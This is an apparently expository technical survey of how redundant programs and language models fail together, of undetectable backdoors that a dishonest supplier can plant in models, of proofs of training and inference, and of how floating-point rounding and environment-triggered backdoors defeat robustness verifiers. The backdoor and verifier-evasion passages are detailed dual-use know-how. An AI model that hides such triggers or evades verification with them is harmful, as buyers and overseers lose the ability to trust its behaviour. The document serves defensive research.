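Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provide a model in which programs fail together even though separate teams write them without communicating. The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Let t be an input's difficulty, meaning the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. For a given input, two separately written programs both fail with probability t × t. Writing E for the average over all inputs, one program fails with probability E[t], and two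 fail together with probability

E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if they failed independently. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard; otherwise, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. One program fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.25% of inputs (1% × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. The table adds a third program and compares these figures with those for systems that all rely on one shared model, which causes every failure.

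| Versions | All fail, if independent | All fail, in this example | All fail, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.0025% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.0000125% | 0.125% | 0.5% |

If the versions failed independently, four would be enough to bring the probability that all fail below one in a billion. In this example it takes 24, because each extra version only halves that probability. Majority voting among three versions doesn't help. On a hard input, each version is wrong half the time, so the majority is also wrong half the time, and the system still fails on 0.5% of inputs.

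Systems that share a model don't fail independently. If two cars' control programs send the same picture to the same vision model and it misreads the picture, both receive the same wrong answer. Even if the code around the model is completely different, adding more versions can't bring the failure rate below the model's unless that code can detect the mistake. Similarly, the two neural network verifiers agreed on false proofs because both used the library auto_LiRPA.

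### Separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. By the rule of three, passing 200 tests supports an upper limit no tighter than 1.5% on a program's failure rate, and the worst program later turned out to fail 0.97% of the time.

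Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Twenty-three programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

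About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. The joint failures often involved programs from both universities.

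The experiment used only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

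Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. One common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain a long, flat triangle.

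Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. But groups of independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged about 0.3. Voting removes a mistake that only one program in a group makes, but not one that two of them share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

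### Language models that make the same mistakes

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the same effect on a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared the rest on typical inputs and on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

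When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made little difference. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, where a backup would be most useful. Stronger models are now available, so the failure rates are out of date, but the newer coding agents that Ron and colleagues used also shared mistakes.

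Voting works badly when models tend to give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since people don't always know in advance which model is best.

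Even a perfect way of choosing among the models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures how often this happens across 67 models. Estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so checking models in pairs can make joint failure seem rarer than it is. The rate also depends on the question format. When the models had to write their own answers to one set of difficult science questions, there were some questions that every model got wrong. When they could pick from a list, there were almost none. With 67 models and a few options, at least one model will probably pick the right answer by luck.

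The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), looks at what makes two models alike. It compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to 14,042. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time; random choice would give 33%. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%.

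In the larger group, coming from the same company raised the agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. But accurate models also tended to share mistakes when neither was true, so buying from different companies is not enough to avoid them. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, because when the official answer is wrong, the study counts two models that agree on the right answer as sharing a mistake.

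Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to grade another. The grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. A carmaker that used one vision model to check another could have the same problem.

Sometimes the connection between models that make the same mistakes is obvious. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, and one of them, which also handles pictures, seems to have been developed from a related text model. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A carmaker that buys a second vision model as a backup may likewise not know that both suppliers started from the same network.

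## Models from a supplier who may not be honest

A buyer who tests a finished model, reads its weights and runs a verifier on it may still miss a backdoor that the supplier planted.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests it on applications that the company has never seen, and it does well. But the company has planted a backdoor. For any application, the company can work out a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve the loan. It can sell this service to people whom the bank would otherwise refuse.

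The bank's test fairly measures accuracy on ordinary applications. If one ordinary application in a billion happens to contain a trigger, a test on 3,000 random applications has about a three-in-a-million chance of including one. If the classifier classifies all 3,000 correctly, the rule of three supports an error rate below 0.1%, which may well be true for ordinary customers. But that estimate does not apply to the company's clients, who are not a random sample because every one of them submits an application with a trigger.

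A proof of correctness shows that a model meets a specification. A proof of origin shows where something came from, such as who released a file, which training run produced the weights, or which model gave an answer. Most of the cryptographic tools now available to the bank prove only origin.

### What a supplier can hide

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three theorems about what a dishonest supplier can hide:

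- If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then for every training method a supplier can deliver backdoored models that no fast algorithm can tell from honest ones by trying inputs and reading the outputs.
- If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers, a supplier can hide a backdoor in one type of network with a single hidden layer of cosine units, even from a fast algorithm that sees every weight and all the training data.
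- If it is hard to find a dense cluster hidden in a random graph, a supplier can do the same in ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can build a deep network with pairs of very different inputs that give almost identical outputs, and hide those pairs from every fast algorithm. The proof covers networks that take whole-number inputs from a limited range and have a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, followed by layers that keep differences within set proportions. Even an algorithm with unlimited time could hardly tell the backdoored networks from honest ones, and the more the first layer compresses the input, the harder it is to tell them apart.

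Unlike the earlier worst-case result about finding triggers, these theorems apply to the models that a dishonest supplier would actually deliver.

### Why a verifier may fail on honest models too

Hidden backdoors also limit what anyone can prove about honest models. Suppose the bank has a fast, sound verifier for local robustness that checks a distance large enough to include the company's tiny changes. In a backdoored classifier, every application has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer. The classifier is therefore not locally robust at any application, so a sound verifier never certifies that it is.

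Suppose the verifier certifies a share p of honestly trained classifiers. The bank could then use it to detect backdoors, because it would approve a share p of the honest models and none of the backdoored ones. But if no fast algorithm can tell the two kinds apart, p must be negligible. The verifier must therefore fail to certify almost all honest models, even if they are robust. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. It also applies to any future training methods that allow such backdoors.

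Conversely, if a fast, sound verifier certifies many honestly trained networks of some type, nobody can plant this kind of backdoor in that type without the verifier detecting it. The image classifiers that their developer trained for tight bounds are an example, since α,β-CROWN proved them robust on up to two thirds of their test pictures. Such a proof depends only on the weights, so it holds whoever trained the network. It rules out triggers within the stated distance of the pictures it covers, but a larger change could still be a trigger.

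It is less clear how much the theorems restrict verification in practice. The first covers every training method but applies only to algorithms that cannot read the weights, and a verifier reads them. The second and third cover networks with one hidden layer, not the deep vision model that the carmaker downloaded. For the cosine networks, Bogdanov and colleagues also report that a fast algorithm without the supplier's secret can find stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered to change the answer) than the supplier can with it. If so, the algorithm must also succeed on honest networks, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the two kinds. The honest networks would then not be robust either, and a verifier would be right to reject them.

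The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues applies to deep networks, but it concerns pairs of distant inputs that share an output, which local robustness allows. Honest networks of the same type also contain such pairs. If they didn't, an algorithm with unlimited time could identify the backdoored networks by searching all the allowed inputs for pairs. The supplier's advantage is knowing where the pairs are. This could be dangerous in a system that compares pictures by their outputs, because the supplier could make it match two pictures that look nothing alike.

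### Proving how a model was trained

The bank could ask for proof that the company ran an agreed training program on agreed data, instead of inspecting the finished classifier. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the bank verify a statement without learning anything else.

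*ZKBoost* (2026) does this for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. A valid proof shows that the supplier knows a dataset matching the commitment, and that running the training algorithm on it produces the committed model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about the data. If the check passes, the supplier almost certainly used only approved examples, skipped no updates and kept to the agreed settings. Both methods prove only how a model was produced, so a model trained faithfully on misleading data would pass.

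Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a supplier who controls these numbers can plant a backdoor even when it runs the agreed program on the agreed data. They suggest that the buyer provide the numbers, that the supplier prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. The buyer's numbers give little protection without a proof of training, because the supplier could ignore them.

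All of this assumes that the bank can say which program to run, as it can when it only needs the company's computers. If the bank hired the company for its expertise, the company chooses the program, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

Proofs of training also take too long to produce for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an old image network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

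In Liang and colleagues' method, the supplier instead proves a test score without revealing the model's weights. The auditor chooses a measure, the supplier commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the supplier can't adjust the model to suit them. The proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. But it only establishes how the model scored on those texts, and the bank's backdoored classifier would pass this test just as it passed the first.

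Spot checks take much less computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that records fingerprints of the weights before and after every update, and of the data used. The program then repeats a random 1% of the updates and compares the results. A supplier who falsifies one update has a 99% chance of escaping these repeats, but one who falsifies 300 has only about a 5% chance (0.99^300). In experiments, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap data on a scale that earlier research had found harmful. Training a language model with two billion parameters took at most 19% longer with the system.

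The practical version depends on a small recording program that runs on the supplier's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the supplier cannot alter or imitate it. The buyer also needs the starting weights. If the supplier chose them, the problem with random numbers remains.

### Proving which model answered

Many buyers never receive the model. A bank that sends applications to the company's server can't see whether the server runs the classifier the bank tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. The remedy is for the supplier to commit to a model and attach to each answer a proof that that model produced it.

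Such proofs became feasible for large language models in 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Anyone can check the proof in 19 seconds on one processor core, without the model's weights. The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version's first choice for the next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time, so the supplier has to serve the whole-number version.

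Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, so they suit models that are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights and handles a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters. Its developers proved the protocol correct in the proof checker Lean but have only tested the programs that carry it out. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model. By default, each proof covers one token. Solberg points out that a reply the server cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

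*Maverick* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation. The customer's computer stores short summaries of the weights in advance and uses them to check the server's large multiplications. The server does no extra computation. For Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes instead of the model's 400. By comparison, FlashProve took 58.8 seconds to prove that one token was computed correctly after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and about 21 seconds to check the proof.

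These systems are still mostly research prototypes. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold zero-knowledge proofs of inference, and judged their cost orders of magnitude too high for commercial use with the largest models. Given Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents, that judgment seems too pessimistic for an occasional audit, but few companies would pay 40 times the computing cost to have every answer proved.

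A proof of inference also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the committed classifier has a backdoor and a customer sends in a trigger, the server can still truthfully prove that this classifier approved the loan. The proof does let the bank confirm that the same model assessed every applicant, and that it is the model the bank tested earlier. The carmaker runs its vision model itself, so it doesn't need such a proof.

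### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can also try to destroy any backdoor without looking for it, but training the model a little more may not work. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every network has an equivalent that standard training by gradient descent leaves unchanged.

They also analyse adding noise when the model is used, which amounts to averaging its answers over nearby inputs. Suppose the loan classifier gives a score between −1 and 1, and the bank replaces the score for each requested amount with the average over all amounts within $1,000. Changing the request by $1 removes a strip one dollar wide from one end of this $2,000 range and adds one at the other end. The average can therefore change by at most 2/2,000, or 0.001, whatever the supplier did to the model. (An application right at the cut-off could still tip over it.)

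This is a proof of robustness, but averaging also blurs differences that matter, so the new scores stay accurate only if the right answer changes gradually with the amount. The proof also covers only small changes. A supplier who knows the range of the averaging can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and a bank that widens the range in response may end up with a useless classifier.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out that a supplier can make a model wrong about everything close to a chosen customer, so averaging the model's answers over close neighbours returns the same wrong answer. They propose testing the model on random inputs from across its whole input range instead.

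The simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u cancels out. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, about 61%. Repeating this 101 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to about 1%. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

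Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to trained models. They prove that the repaired answers are essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. They assume nothing about the supplier, but they do assume that the true answers follow a simple pattern, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Some credit scores might fit such a pattern, but nobody has shown anything similar for pictures of obstacles. The guarantee also covers only hidden control by the supplier. The repaired model is accurate on average but can still be wrong about a particular customer.

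### Signed files and inventories

The simplest records, such as digital signatures, don't describe the model's behaviour. A signature only identifies who released a file, so a dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model.

Signing systems can also fail. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore, a system for signing software, that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access. While such a flaw exists, a valid signature may not even prove origin.

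For the deep networks in their theorem, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a proof of origin built into the model. The trainer keeps a short secret, which anyone who receives it can check by running the model on two inputs. Nobody else can produce such a secret in a reasonable time, even with all the weights. But this secret is the backdoor itself, so revealing it to prove authorship gives the backdoor away. The trainer could avoid this by using a zero-knowledge proof to show that they know the secret without revealing it.

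An inventory of an AI system's components is often called an AI bill of materials. *AI Supply Chain Integrity* (Hemingway, 2026) presents it as a way for organisations to see what their AI systems are built from. Software can also act on the inventory automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a group of servers that blocked a correctly signed model because its inventory showed an unacceptable licence.

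An inventory's accuracy depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever fills it in, and even an accurate inventory doesn't show that any component works correctly. If a shared component turns out to be faulty, though, the inventory shows which products contain it. The carmaker could also use it to check whether its backup vision model started from the same network as the first.

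## Differences between the proved model and the running one

A proof about a vision model may not hold for the software in a car, even if the carmaker knows exactly which model it has. Most verifiers treat the model as a function on real numbers, but the car's computer rounds the result of almost every operation.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store such numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. At around 10^16 it can represent only even whole numbers, so a computer that adds 1 to 10^16 rounds the answer back to 10^16. As a result,

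(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0, but

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic, both are 1. Networks more often use the 32-bit format, where the same thing happens at about 17 million.

A single unit in a network may add thousands of products. A graphics processor splits the sum into parts and combines them in an order that can depend on the chip, the library and the number of pictures it handles at once. The numbers in an ordinary network rarely differ in size as much as 10^16 and 1, so the final scores usually differ only slightly, but a slight difference can make a proved property false. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). On real numbers, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about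 15.000003 gives 0.93749994, so a proof of this property over the real numbers does not hold for the program.

### An early demonstration

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can falsify the results of a complete verifier. They used MIPVerify on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 pictures. For each classifier, they took 32 pictures and adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove the answer robust. They then looked for an allowed change that altered the label when the network ran.

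The PyTorch library offers several ways to compute a convolution, the main operation in these networks. They give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently. Jia and Rinard tried five of them on all 64 pictures and found a false proof in 82 of the 320 cases. The method with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of these, and the method with the fewest false proofs accounted for 8.

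Jia and Rinard chose these pictures to be at the very limit of what the verifier could prove, so the 82 cases don't mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are false. Looser verifiers have some protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit pictures robust but none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness so close to the limit. That protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights. They built a network that CROWN certified as robust, then found inputs that violated the claim under all five methods.

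Jia and Rinard point out that leaving a margin for rounding error, such as proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, does not guarantee that the claim holds for the running network. A network's maker can scale the network's internal numbers so that rounding errors exceed any fixed margin.

Restricting the network to a grid of values makes the order of addition irrelevant. If every weight and internal value is a multiple of some fixed step, the exact sum is also a multiple of a known step, and rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple removes any error smaller than half that step. But the restricted network is a different network, so someone has to train it to be accurate and then verify it.

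### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network as a function on real numbers. It is practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed program could produce. When the order of addition varies from run to run, the same image can produce different outputs, and a practically sound proof has to cover them all.

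Running the verifier in exact arithmetic makes its result about the real-number function more reliable, but does not account for rounding in the running model. Many verifiers already account for their own rounding by using interval arithmetic, rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. The earlier sum shows why this is not enough. A verifier that computes (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 needs no rounding, so it returns exactly 1 and misses the 0 that a computer gets by adding in the other order. A verifier that computes (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 instead gets the range from 0 to 2, which includes both answers.

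Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a deployed program may add numbers in any order, interval arithmetic in some order will always miss a possible output for some sums. More elaborate methods that track linear formulas or zonotopes have the same weakness. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them doesn't reliably produce the extreme result, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

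They also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. The test networks were versions of one digit classifier with backdoors triggered by the computing environment instead of the picture. One such network labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly in a harmless environment, but only 0.11% in an environment that triggered the backdoor.

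All ten verifier configurations missed a backdoor that depended on the number format. Szász and colleagues also built three backdoors that depended on the order of addition. All ten configurations detected the easiest, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. The researchers attribute those four detections to luck, such as a verifier happening to compute wider bounds.

The researchers tested whether real systems would trigger the order-based backdoors by running the networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten pictures. The easiest backdoor was active in five of the eight. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, handling ten pictures at a time instead of one raised the accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. The hardest backdoor was active in none, so missing it counts as a failure only if a verifier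 must allow for every possible order. The researchers argue that it must, because the orders that a complicated system might use are hard to list.

These networks were deliberately built with backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks behave very differently on different machines. The result matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. A carmaker could verify and test a vision model on its office computers, find nothing wrong, and then install it on a chip that triggers the backdoor.

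Szász and colleagues describe a case where the problem is manageable, though they don't offer a practically sound verifier. If the program always adds numbers in one known order, interval arithmetic that follows the same order, number format and rounding rules is practically sound. A carmaker that controls the chip and software in its cars could try to arrange this, but the publisher of a shared model cannot, because it doesn't know where the model will run.

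### A certifier with a proof of its own

Apart from any rounding in the network, the verifier's own code may contain errors, and most verifiers are too complicated for anyone to prove their code correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved theirs correct by choosing a simpler method, described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. Their certifier first computes an upper limit L on how fast the lead of one score over another can change as the input moves. Suppose the winning label leads by 2 points, L is 4, and the allowed distance is 0.3. The lead can shrink by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so no allowed change alters the label.

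Tobler and colleagues had good reason to want verified code, because they found two bugs and a rounding flaw in an earlier program that uses this method. One bug could make L far too small when somebody had tampered with the weights. For a digit classifier tampered with in this way, the program certified nearly all of 10,000 test pictures, but Tobler and colleagues found alterations within the certified distance that changed the label for 8,682 of them. Even without bugs, the program's way of computing L was unsafe, because it approaches the true value from below and may stop too soon.

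The new certifier approaches L from above and calculates with exact fractions. The verifier built into the programming language Dafny checked a proof that the code is correct, taking two standard facts about matrices as given. The certifier is almost as precise as the unverified program, approving 95.74% of test pictures for a digit classifier compared with 95.76%. However, it took 19 hours to compute L for a CIFAR-10 network, and it handles only fully connected ReLU networks whose units add no constant to their weighted sums. Its theorem is still about a network that calculates with real numbers.

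### Certificates that allow for rounding

The certifier's caution might make up for this, since L usually overstates how fast the scores can change. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether it does on the same three image classifiers and found counterexamples to the verified certificates at distances of about two millionths or less. A search starting from ordinary test pictures found none at the distances people normally use.

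Murray then altered the weights to make the network's rounding errors much larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. The certifier's proof was correct, but it applied to a network with no rounding errors.

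Murray addresses this by requiring a larger lead. In the example above, the lead of 2 points must exceed 1.2 plus an upper limit on the effect of rounding, both at the picture and at every input within 0.3 of it. The certificate remains valid if that limit is 0.1, but the certifier refuses to issue one if it is 0.9. A developer can often lower the limit before release by running the model in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how much rounding actually changes its values. The table shows the share of test inputs that the certifier approved for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic.

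| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

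Allowing for rounding causes only a small loss, except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and the numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture are large compared with the tiny distance that the certificate covers. The size of the network doesn't explain the difference, since the classifier for 62 characters has the same architecture and lost little more than one percentage point. The number format matters even more. Allowing for rounding caused no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier approved no inputs. This is a serious limit because many specialised chips use 16 bits or fewer.

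Murray also compared the method with ERAN, an existing tool that accounts for rounding. ERAN's standard 32-bit analysis did well on MNIST but proved almost nothing on the other four image tasks. Murray's method was also faster, computing L for the CIFAR-10 network in 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours.

The proof assistant Rocq has checked Murray's theorems, but the certifier that produced these numbers is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which Murray tested but did not verify. Tobler and colleagues have verified code, but for a theorem that ignores rounding in the network. Nobody has yet verified code for a theorem that includes rounding, as Murray's does.

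### Verifying the C program

Another approach is to verify the program itself rather than an idealised network. Tools for verifying C code can model floating-point arithmetic at the level of individual bits, and Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on neural networks. They wrote 912 tasks, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They established the answers to nearly all the tasks in advance and gave each tool 15 minutes per task.

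On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest undecided. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC had 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. All of the researchers help to develop ESBMC, though they ran it unmodified. Most wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but do no other harm. However, PeSCo reported ten faulty programs as safe.

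On average, the tools solved 42% of the tasks about single layers, 3% of 296 tasks about small control networks from the contest for neural network verifiers, and none of another 35 tasks from that contest. Rounding alone does not put the verification problem in a harder complexity class for an ordinary 32-bit network. But tools for C code lack the specialised bounds that make neural network verifiers fast, and Manino and colleagues plan to adapt those methods.

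The main results are for the 2024 versions of the tools, and later progress has been uneven. ESBMC's correct answers rose to 231 in 2025, but it also gave ten wrong ones. In 2026, it gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

### Modified copies of a shared model

Users change the shared models they download, so even if the publisher verifies a model for everybody, the proof may not cover the versions they run. Some users fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Others compress it by storing the weights with fewer digits (quantization) or deleting some of the connections (pruning). Fine-tuning and compression both produce a different function, even in exact arithmetic with no rounding. Other users keep the weights but recompile the model or move it to another chip, which changes the rounding.

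Compressing a network can make a property false even if it was correctly proved for the original. Suppose a network with one weight outputs 0.96x, for x between 0 and 1, and the publisher has proved that the output never exceeds 0.98. A user who rounds the weight to one decimal place gets a network that outputs 1.0x, which exceeds that limit when x is 1.

The most convenient kind of proof would cover many sets of weights from the start. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes how to do this by replacing each weight with an interval and bounding the output for all weights in those intervals. In the small example, the publisher could prove the limit of 0.98 for every weight from 0.94 to 0.98. The proof would then cover a user who rounds 0.96 to 0.95, who only has to check that 0.95 is in that range, but not a user who rounds to 1.0.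 For a large network, wide intervals make the bounds so loose that the proof fails, so a proof can cover only modest changes in advance.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for changes to the last layer, where fine-tuning often takes place. Suppose the original proof shows that an output stays at least 0.5 above the forbidden region, and that the list of values entering the last layer never has a length (the square root of the sum of the squares) above 10. If the changes to the weights, measured in the same way, are at most 0.05 in size, the output can move by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the same proof still works. Fine-tuning for a new task may well change the weights by more than 0.05.

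Larger changes require verifying the new network, but the old proof can speed up the work. Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, records the splits that a branch-and-bound verifier made for the original network, drops those that helped little, and starts verifying the modified network from the cases that remain. It then computes new bounds for each case and splits further where necessary. In one example, a digit classifier with its weights stored in 16 bits, this cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The average speedup was much smaller, at 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

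IVAN requires the record of the original proof, the same property, and a modified network with the same arrangement of units. The record doesn't have to be trusted, because its cases always cover every possibility and the tool checks each one again. A misleading record can slow the tool down but cannot produce a false proof. A publisher could therefore supply the record with the model, and a buyer who doesn't trust the publisher could still use it.

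Pruning can remove units, so records of this kind may no longer fit the pruned network. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) instead stores smaller pieces of the proof, each a minimal set of on/off states that cannot occur together in a counterexample. It checks which of these contradictions still hold in the modified network and searches again only where they fail.

How much of a proof survives depends on how the network is compressed. When Li and Li reduced the precision of the weights in the ACAS Xu networks, every proof kept at least 90% of its contradictions, and 17.4% of the proofs kept all of them. When they deleted a fifth of the connections in small digit classifiers, fewer than half of the proofs kept 80% or more of their contradictions, and about one in six kept less than 20%. Reusing the proofs made verification 14.1 times faster on average in the first experiment and 9.2 times faster in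 the second, although three of the cases in the second became much slower. These speedups are relative to Li and Li's own basic verifier, not the fastest tools, and their largest digit classifier had only 200 hidden units.

An earlier method covers both kinds of compression for incomplete verifiers. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) report in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* that it made the verifier DeepZ up to 4.1 times faster. Proof transfer saves computing time, but each user still has to run a verifier on the modified model, and most users of shared models don't even run one on the original.

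### The trusted base

Every proof depends on things it doesn't cover. Engineers call these the trusted base, and they all have to work correctly for the proof to hold in the product. For the braking car's vision model, the trusted base includes at least the verifier, the file converter, the compiler, the runtime library and the chip.

SoundnessBench revealed bugs in verifiers by using networks with hidden counterexamples. A small proof checker can replace the verifier in the trusted base, but something must always be trusted. Murray's theorems, for example, rely on Rocq and on a list of standard facts about matrices.

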